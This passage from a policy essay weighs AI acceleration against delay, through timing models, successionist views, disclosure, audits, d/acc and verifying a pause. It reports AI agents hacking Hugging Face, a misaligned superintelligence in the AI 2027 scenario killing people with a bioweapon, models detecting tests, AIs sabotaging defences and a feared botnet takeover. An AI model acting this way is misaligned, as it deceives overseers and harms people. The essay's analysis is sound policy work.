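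Facts matter just as much as values in Jones's work. In a simpler version of the model with log utility, if each year of AI use carries a 1% extinction risk, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for consumption 55 times higher. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is to shut AI down immediately. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", so the useful result is how sensitive the best choice is to the assumed risk.

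Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts far more weight on cures. His 2019 paper on dangerous inventions had alarmed the founders of e/acc, but this one helps their side. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. In that case, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls to about 33%. The 97% figure also comes from comparing "now" with "never", so it is little help in judging a short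 delay.

Bostrom's next model does allow for delay. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once when the initial risk is below about 19%, wait around eight months when it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years when it is 50%. The 19% threshold is close to the 20% from the break-even sum above because a year's delay does about the same harm in both models, losing 2% of the benefits in one and the lives of 2.5% of the people in the other.

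Bostrom then lets r, the rate of safety progress, depend on timing. Before anyone has built human-level AI, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In his model, the best policy is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

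Bostrom also takes q seriously. He worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, or those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy and so never in a hurry. He thinks the danger is smallest when a leading company pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, because the pause ends once a rival catches up, and greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because nobody could carry on.

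In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. According to Bostrom's model, older people should generally want an earlier AI launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He might accept Bostrom's reasoning about older people and still want delay, simply because he thinks the risk is so high.

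### Present people and future people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He had planned to analyse the question for future generations too, but in the forum version he left that for work that "might never get done". Counting future generations can greatly change the conclusion. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction matters more than getting new technology sooner, because extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed.

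Barnett rejects that argument as a basis for policy. He says that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and that voters would never accept a terrible war because of such a forecast. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the wait. With V at 50, the break-even model gives the same answer in both cases.

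Under Grace's post, several people gave their own exchange rates:

- Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay should reduce the risk by at least one percentage point. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that this gives no weight to people who aren't born yet.
- Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, would accept a year's delay for about 0.1 points, or for 0.002 if the deaths during the delay were its only cost.
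- A commenter called habryka guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01 points.

These rates imply different values of V. One point per year means V is 100, and 0.01 points per year means V is 10,000. The gap partly reflects different beliefs about what else might go wrong during a delay, but much of it comes from disagreement about whose interests count.

In the model, caring about the far future can favour either side. As V grows, the years lost to even a long delay become negligible, but a permanent ban becomes as bad as extinction, so the test reduces to whether p × r is greater than q. A doomer can reasonably reply that a ban leaves people alive to change their minds, but someone who cares about future generations should still worry about q as well.

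Jones finds that giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but that the acceptable risk can go above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every future generation would also live longer. The higher figure assumes that people could never get those longer lives any other way. If they could wait and build safer AI later, they would have much less reason to take that risk.

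### People who would accept AI successors

A small group disagrees with almost everyone else about what counts as a catastrophe. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk agreed that he was pro-human, according to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The views of e/acc's founders are closer to Page's.

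Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who had thought the field consisted of optimists and doomers until he met people who asked why it would matter if AI took over. He called them the "cheerful apocalyptics". One of them is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Price calling their view "a niche position" with some influential believers.

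Barnett has a milder view. He says that if AI killed the eight billion people now alive, it would be an absolute disaster for them, and he wants to avoid it. But he calls it a catastrophe of replacement, unlike an asteroid strike, because the AI systems could go on to build their own civilisation. He expects sophisticated AI systems to matter morally, so he doesn't think the long-term future would be lost.

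For someone who cares about the far future but not about whether humans are in it, extinction by AI means losing only the present generation, while a permanent ban on AI might mean losing nearly everything. Under Grace's post, a commenter called lumpenspace took this view furthest, defining doom as a silent universe with no intelligence in it and concluding that building AI makes doom less likely. No evidence about whether AI would kill people could change that conclusion.

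Greenblatt made a good objection to Barnett. Even if AI systems have moral value, some AI civilisations could be vastly better than others, so it would still matter which one people built. People who accept AI successors therefore also have a reason to want careful development, though not necessarily human control.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay implicitly assumes that the human species deserves priority. Many doomers could openly accept that assumption, as Musk did. Most people would probably also choose their grandchildren over a machine, however clever, to inherit the world.

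It is unclear how many people would accept replacement. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that such views will spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The writer Jasmine Sun is more worried about who holds them. In an interview with Qureshi, she said it is hard to make progress on safety policy when prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control. Very few people know how to build frontier AI, so a view that is rare among the public could still matter a lot inside a laboratory.

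### Do most opponents of regulation differ on facts?

Knight Lee, a commenter under Grace's post, made the claim most directly. Lee thinks most people who oppose AI regulation either don't expect human-level AI soon enough to matter or are almost certain it will treat humans well. Adam Kaufman disagreed with the general picture, arguing that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that does what humans want, while others wouldn't accept a 10% chance of death.

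Lee is probably right about most opponents, although no survey seems to settle it. Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, which is a claim about facts. The argument that America must beat China is also mostly about facts, because it concerns how bad the world would be if China won. But Lee's list leaves out people who oppose AI laws because they expect big companies to capture them or governments to expand them. These people could think AI is quite dangerous and still oppose a particular bill. Their expectation is also a factual belief, but it is about governments, so new evidence about AI wouldn't change it.

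Barnett is a good test case because he told Grace that his disagreements often come down to values. He puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and he doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it much. He thinks people make technology safe mainly by using it widely and fixing what goes wrong, as they did with planes and lifts. Greenblatt thinks a two-year pause, timed for when AI can do the safety research itself, would roughly halve the risk of an AI takeover.

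Swapping their numbers shows which difference matters more, assuming that takeover and extinction count as the same thing and q is zero. Barnett thinks common sense would require about one point of risk reduction per year of delay, so V is 100. With his 4% risk and Greenblatt's pause, the benefit is two years, which equals the delay. With Greenblatt's rate of 0.1 points, V is 1,000. But if the pause removes only 1% of the 4% risk, in line with Barnett's doubts, the benefit is 0.4 years, well short of the two-year delay. So if Barnett is right about how little the pause would achieve, it isn't worthwhile even with Greenblatt's values.

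Barnett seems to agree, writing later in the same exchange that their core disagreement "primarily stems from differing factual assumptions". Values can still decide the question at the extremes. At habryka's rate, even a pause that removes 1% of a 4% risk is worth two years of delay, provided the chance that it becomes permanent is below one in 5,000.

A factual disagreement can still be hard to resolve. A Forecasting Research Institute study, later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), asked participants to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the danger. They expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups' estimates, and neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The participants made their forecasts well before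 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the gap might be smaller now, although Trump made his remark about a hoax after the hack.

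## Which policies would serve both sides?

Many policies proposed as common ground cause almost no delay. With c at zero in the break-even model, V cancels out, and a measure is worth having when p × r is greater than q. Suppose a disclosure law removes 1% of the risk of catastrophe. At the worried forecasters' estimate of 20%, the law is worth having if its chance of leading to a permanent ban is below one in 500. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, that chance would have to be below about one in 83,000.

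An accelerationist who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely needs a reason other than preventing it to support a law, because nobody can be sure enough how the law will expand over time.

### Disclosure

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most expensive models for safety and face liability if they took too little care. Dean Ball, a critic of heavy regulation then at the free-market Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of catastrophe, disagreed about the bill before and after the veto. But when they talked privately, they found they agreed on much else, and in October they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

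They started from how little anyone knew. Some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing, while others expected something like a new species, and the leading companies now rarely published their most advanced research. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the public couldn't sensibly decide what to regulate, or what to leave alone, without knowing what companies were building. They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

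1. A company tells the public when it first sees a major new capability in one of its models, judged by its own safety plan. It doesn't have to explain how it got there. The federal AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. Companies publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does with its model spec. Users can then tell a malfunction from intended behaviour, and outsiders can find flaws in the rules. Ball and Kokotajlo also think people have a democratic right to know what principles these systems follow.
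3. Companies publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will pursue its intended goals or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They may black out trade secrets. Anyone can criticise a safety case, but no regulator has to approve it.
4. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the last version of SB 1047 came close to the ideal on this point, and suggested starting from its text.

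Leaving out regulatory approval makes the package much easier for accelerationists to accept. A company with a weak safety case may be embarrassed, but it can still release its model immediately, and small firms don't have to wait for a licence that big firms already have. Disclosure also spreads knowledge that a few companies now keep to themselves, which should appeal to accelerationists who favour open weights. Doomers get an early warning. If a company's models became able to do its research, outsiders could find out before the results reached a product.

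Support has since widened. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that includes Yoshua Bengio, and California's SB 53 made versions of several of these measures law in 2025. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that a single catastrophic failure "could halt progress for decades", which gives accelerationists their own reason to support transparency. Andreessen's nuclear power example can also support this argument, since an industry that fears overreaction has good reason to prevent the first accident. But Andreessen would suspect Anthropic, which can afford the compliance staff, of being a bootlegger.

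One weakness is that companies judge new capabilities by their own safety plans, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. Another is that rivals, including Chinese ones, would learn from an announcement that something is possible, even if the company's name were hidden. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety information to government, other companies and civil society. A company could then give officials the most sensitive findings and the public a shorter version.

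Accelerationists also worry about which companies a law would cover. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, didn't think the bill threatened open-source developers, but he came to see this kind of threshold as fragile. He pointed out in *d/acc* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for only $6 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. That would spare startups but miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

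### Incidents and whistleblowers

Aviation authorities investigate crashes and near misses and publish what they learn. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) calls for a similar public system for AI, with government funding and powers to investigate. Volunteers already collect public reports of AI incidents, but they can't make a company hand over its records. After the Hugging Face hack, METR learned from the agents' transcripts that some agents had questioned the attack, which volunteers couldn't have learned from the news.

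Arnold and Toner hoped to reconcile doomers with people who worry about AI's present harms, and treated Silicon Valley's investors as opponents of both. But they quoted a technology executive who wanted no regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". Anyone who holds that view should want good records of harm. The records might also help accelerationists, if they show that serious incidents are rare or that companies fix problems quickly.

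One worry is that incident reports will lead to headlines and lawsuits, and that the headlines will lead to the kind of rules that Andreessen blames for the decline of nuclear power. American aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have been protected from most penalties, because regulators care more about hearing of a near miss than about punishing it. A similar promise to AI companies would make reporting easier to accept, though some doomers would object to letting companies avoid penalties. Incident reports also help with the worst case only if smaller failures come first, and the events of 2026 suggest that some do.

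Whistleblower protection covers what companies choose not to report. The law would forbid a company to punish an employee who takes a concern to the authorities, which would burden an honest company very little. It addresses doomers' fear that staff will see a danger and stay quiet, and it should also appeal to people who suspect big AI companies of misleading the public, as many accelerationists do. A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would cover little, because there are few AI laws to break. If it also covers "extreme risks", as Ball and Kokotajlo wanted, employees must judge what counts, and a company may fear that its secrets will leak. Letting employees report to a government office instead of a newspaper would deal with much of this.

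### Government testers and outside auditors

A government that can't test a model has to take the company's word for what the model can do. Arnold and Toner found federal agencies underfunded and short of people who understood AI, and proposed better pay and faster hiring. They also wanted more money for the science of measurement, because tests were so unstandardised that marketing teams could pick whichever results looked best. The need has probably grown since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and warns that existing institutions are not equipped for the problems it will bring.

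Accelerationists have two reasons to agree. Regulators who depend on companies for their expertise are easy to capture, and anyone who sees AI as a contest with China will want to know what Chinese models can do. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to speed up American AI, called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. By then, Ball had joined the White House science office.

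Libertarian accelerationists have less to gain, because an office that tests models could later start licensing them. Doomers object that tests may not catch a model that can detect when it is being tested. Testing also has its own risks, as the UK government's cybersecurity tests showed in July 2026, so a testing office needs good containment as well as good staff.

With outside audits, private firms would do some of this work. Arnold and Toner think AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework", and they suggest that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an independent auditor has certified them. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had been paying its auditor handsomely. An auditor that an AI company chooses and pays would also be tempted to go easy on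 its client.

Auditors also need freedom to report what they find. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance any information they want to publish. An audit under those terms may reassure the public more than it should. Large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, so support for outside audits is no longer confined to doomers, but what the auditors may see and publish will matter more than whether they are hired.

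### Public money for safety research

*Nonpartisan AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, looks for research that passes two tests. It should be very useful even if AI turns out not to be dangerous, and it should probably be enough to prevent disaster if AI is dangerous and the research succeeds. The post suggests questions about obedience to the law:

- Can a company stop its model from breaking the law while it carries out a user's instructions?
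- Can the developer of an open model make its safeguards hard to remove?
- When an AI does break the law, can engineers find out why?

The post expresses hope that such work, under the name "AI Lawfulness", could attract government money without taking a side. A commenter added that almost everyone could support securing AI laboratories against powerful adversaries.

This is clever, and it easily passes the first test. Customers want agents that don't commit crimes, and the 2025 Action Plan also called for investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Funding research doesn't restrict anyone, so q is close to zero. The second test is much harder to pass because a very capable system might gain power without breaking any law, or might obey the law only until it no longer had to. Some accelerationists would also dislike a model that enforces every rule a government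 writes, and the post also raises the problem of laws that everyone breaks.

Doomers are also cautious because research that makes models more obedient makes them more profitable, so it can speed up the race it was supposed to make safer. They would prefer public money to go to problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve, such as detecting hidden aims in a model. Accelerationists might rank those problems lower, but it would be odd for them to oppose a modest grant programme.

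### Defensive technology and d/acc

A government can counter cyberattacks and engineered viruses by hunting for likely attackers or by making their attacks fail. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto from the month before, builds a philosophy around the second approach. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delay is very harmful and criticised regulators for holding up vaccines, but he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies ahead of others.

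Buterin would promote technologies that make it easier to protect people rather than attack them, especially those that work without a central authority.

| Threat | Technologies Buterin favours | Controls they could make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, cheap air tests, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines that clinics can make locally | Lockdowns and vaccine mandates |
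| Hacking | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, software with mathematical proofs of correctness, ways to prove a fact about yourself without revealing who you are | Surveillance and identity checks |
| Deception | Scam warnings, prediction markets, Community Notes (fact-checks that users with opposing politics both rate as helpful) | Censorship |
| War and disaster | Satellite internet, solar power and batteries, local manufacturing | Reliance on long supply chains |

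The link between defence and freedom is the most original part of Buterin's argument. When attacking is easy, people live in constant danger, and somebody can offer to protect them and then stay in charge. Communities can look after themselves if defending is easy. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with most of its power in the hands of local governments, and he contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppe. The geography is weak evidence, since mountains have also sheltered many warlords, but the general point seems right. For example, a city with clean indoor air has less reason to close its restaurants in an epidemic.

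This is also a response to the 2019 Bostrom paper that alarmed the founders of e/acc. Buterin would try to make the world harder to wreck instead of having a world government watch everybody. He worries about surveillance as much as the e/acc founders do, but he thinks just spreading AI widely leaves the underlying danger in place.

He also found little support for putting a trusted group in charge. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would prefer one organisation to monopolise advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it. Most chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. A cryptocurrency founder's readers are not typical of the public, but many are the kind of technologist that e/acc hopes to recruit.

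Buterin thanked both Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, an investor at a16z who later became a White House adviser on AI, for reviewing the essay. Their reviews weren't necessarily endorsements, but few other documents in this debate have had help from both sides. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about d/acc, both camps found the essay basically reasonable. That may be partly because Buterin asks accelerationists to build things. He noted that safety advocates mostly tell AI developers to stop, whereas e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes.

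Defence still has practical problems. Many defensive tools can also help attackers, such as an AI that finds software flaws. Markets also supply too little clean air and secure open-source software, because people benefit from them without paying. Buterin's own disease projects began with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency. Public money could fill the funding gap, as it does for national defence, though libertarians would want to keep the programme small. Some disease defence would also involve modest central control, such as having laboratories check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, which the 2025 Action Plan supported. Buterin observed that anyone can design a sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive it within five days.

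A recent example comes from cryptography. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist attack by quantum computers) after recent advances in code-breaking. Switching would take a lot of work for anyone who runs a computer system, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop building AI.

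### Would defences hold against a superintelligence?

In 2023, Buterin hoped people would build AI as a set of tools and later merge with it, through devices that connect brains to computers, so that humans kept control as the machines improved. He didn't claim that better air filters would stop a superintelligence. The reply he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to rebuild the world's defences, and someone also has to slow the dangerous work down.

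In 2025 Buterin offered two fallbacks. The first was liability for harm, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and misuses, giving them a strong reason to secure it. The second, which he would want only if liability weren't enough, was a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Few accelerationists would ever accept such a switch, so d/acc stops being common ground at about this point.

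That July, Buterin (2025) tested his defences against *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, a company and the US government trust a superintelligence that is secretly misaligned, and it kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* accepted most of the scenario but disputed the ending. By 2030 in the story, AI has cured cancer and ageing and can cover the countryside with factories. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can do that, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings, and wearable devices might treat infections as they begin.

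Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that there might be nobody left to build the defences. He conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular attack and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But he expected the leading company's AI to be so far ahead that a friendly rival six months behind would lose. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that if all the best AIs were on the same side, they could supply bad defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

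Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, was more hopeful. He argued that new physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month lead might not matter much. He also suggested that human experts could list the best defences themselves and compare their list with the AI's. A suspicious omission from the AI's list would be evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo thought the company's staff would probably never agree on what counted as suspicious.

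How well d/acc would protect against an AI takeover depends mainly on whether people have at least one AI they can trust that is nearly as capable as the one they are defending against. With such an AI, defences could make a takeover much harder. If every leading system is misaligned, filters and secure software installed beforehand might delay a takeover, but any new defences would come from the misaligned systems themselves. D/acc looks much stronger against human terrorists, or against AI agents no smarter than those that hacked Hugging Face.

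Buterin has kept to the approach as forecasts have shortened. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he opposed a plan for safety-minded companies to race ahead, build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. He thought this amounted to the same thing as an openly nationalist race. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his alternative as a combination of distributed defences, open access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

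### Where two rival forecasts agree

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* attended a workshop at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought together Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from *AI 2027* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from *AI as Normal Technology* to write down what they agreed on. Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

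Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor made progress partly by turning their dispute about the future into if-then statements. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's group accepted that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if it arrived within a decade, things would not be normal at all. They could then look for policies that made sense in either case.

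They agreed that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better protection. They wanted governments to build technical expertise, and outside researchers to have legal protection when testing models. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI-driven progress would be dangerous, so the public should hear about capabilities and safety incidents quickly.

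The authors went further than Ball and Kokotajlo in opposing autonomous AI control of critical systems, which they said included nuclear weapons, data centres and technology companies. Most accelerationists could accept this for nuclear weapons, but applying it to technology companies would hinder plans to automate research, which many accelerationists look forward to. Kokotajlo's group did not want AI kept off the market. All five thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, because people benefit from the products and defenders learn to use them.

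They disagreed about what happens if alignment fails. All five thought alignment was unsolved and wanted safeguards that would work without it, such as giving no AI enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can manage the risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that control without alignment isn't enough. This is close to the dispute over d/acc, which depended on whether defenders had a trustworthy AI.

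Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find. Each side backs the policies on the joint list for its own reasons and keeps its own forecast, so the list isn't really a middle ground. Other opponents could usefully copy this method. But the exchange is weak evidence about accelerationists, because Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about AI's speed and neither is campaigning for more of it. Kokotajlo helped write both this list and the 2024 proposal, so the two aren't independent evidence of what doomers will accept. MIRI, which wants a ban, did not sign either document.

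The list may also age quickly. The authors all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. If superintelligence arrived by early 2028, as Jurkovic forecast in 2026, the two views would recommend the same policies for a much shorter time.

### Wanted or only tolerated?

Accelerationists and doomers both have reasons to want defences against hacking and disease that don't depend on the other side being right about AI. Government testing of AI would serve doomers and the accelerationists who care about China nearly as well, but Guillaume Verdon's followers would at best tolerate it. Companies need safety research anyway, so few people would oppose it, though doomers want far more of it and would choose different problems.

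Doomers want disclosure, incident reports and audits, while many accelerationists would tolerate them to avoid something stricter. That support may vanish once the threat of stricter law goes away. Accelerationists want AI products to spread faster, which doomers such as Kokotajlo can accept. A package that included both kinds of policy might last longer than either alone, because each side would lose something by walking away.

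It is less clear whether these measures would reduce the risk of losing control to a superintelligence. Safety research could help developers specify and check what a model will do, if it succeeds in time. Defences might make some mistakes recoverable. Disclosure would let outsiders see recursive self-improvement begin, but nothing in the 2024 proposal would slow it down. None of the shared measures would do much about competition, so a company that stopped would lose ground to its rivals even if it had published a frightening safety case. Transformer cites fears that companies won't have time to prepare suitable safeguards, in which case disclosure would mainly show outsiders that the safeguards weren't ready.

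Disclosure and testing would therefore benefit doomers mainly indirectly. They could show that p is high, which might persuade politicians to accept measures they now reject. They could also show that p is low, which should make doomers less keen on a pause. Anthropic makes roughly this argument when it says transparency could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. But an accelerationist who is confident that governments overreact will see the prospect of further regulation as a reason to oppose disclosure and testing.

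Kokotajlo's later work gives that accelerationist some support. In 2024 he asked companies to publish a few documents. In his newer project, AI 2040, he and his colleagues recommend a deal between the United States and China to make AI development safe. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres. Kokotajlo may well be right that superintelligence calls for that much openness. But he was one of the two people who proposed the mildest form of disclosure, and he now wants a far stronger one, so accelerationists have reason to ask for limits written into any law they agree to.

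## On which policies do their interests conflict?

Accelerationists can accept a well-drafted disclosure law because disclosure needn't slow AI development, whereas a pause is meant to slow it. With V at 50 in the break-even model, a measure that removed the entire risk would justify at most about three weeks of delay on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, but up to ten years on the worried forecasters' 20%. Careful drafting won't resolve a disagreement that large. Open weights and licensing divide the camps in a similar way, though each has a weaker version that some people on both sides might accept. Chip export controls divide each camp internally.

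### What a pause would require

The parties to a pause must first agree on which developers it covers, what those developers may not do, and what starts and ends it. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out an early scheme in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain kinds of research, the other developers are told and stop related work, and they all resume only once they have met agreed safety standards. One problem is that a developer that tests honestly is more likely to trigger a pause across the industry, so every developer has a reason to test less rigorously. The scheme may also conflict with competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel.

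No major AI laboratory wants to be the first to pause. A protest group called Stop the AI Race asks the head of each one to promise a pause if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the group's march, admired the demand because companies could meet it. A company that made the promise would not have to pause if its rivals refused. The difficulty is mostly in making the commitments credible, because each company would need some way to see what the others were doing, including those in China.

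Inspectors could measure several things:

- **Computing power.** Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that computer clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous models, or might be already. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.
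- **Prediction error.** Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.
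- **The research itself.** Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could hold its loss steady and still build a much more capable agent. Anthropic's measurements come closer to capturing what doomers fear, AI systems building their successors with nobody in charge, but they are also the hardest to check because someone from outside has to inspect the company.

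Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had invited METR, so American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese inspectors in an American one, would probably see much less.

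The Toda Peace Institute recommends borrowing from arms control, where rivals verified treaties despite distrusting each other. Under its proposal, a body with broader membership than any one coalition, with the United Nations involved, would certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The arms control precedent is encouraging, but inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one. An inspector judging whether a laboratory is automating its research too fast may have to learn methods that a rival would want to copy.

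### The call to pace the frontier

AI laboratories began asking for help managing the pace of development in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

In July, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that any company or country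 that held back alone would lose too much.

The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster scientific and technological progress, later put the number at over 1,300. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from elsewhere. The signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

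Dean Ball, the critic of heavy regulation who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed the request. His signature is some evidence that the request can appeal beyond the doomers. That evidence is weaker because Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

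On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

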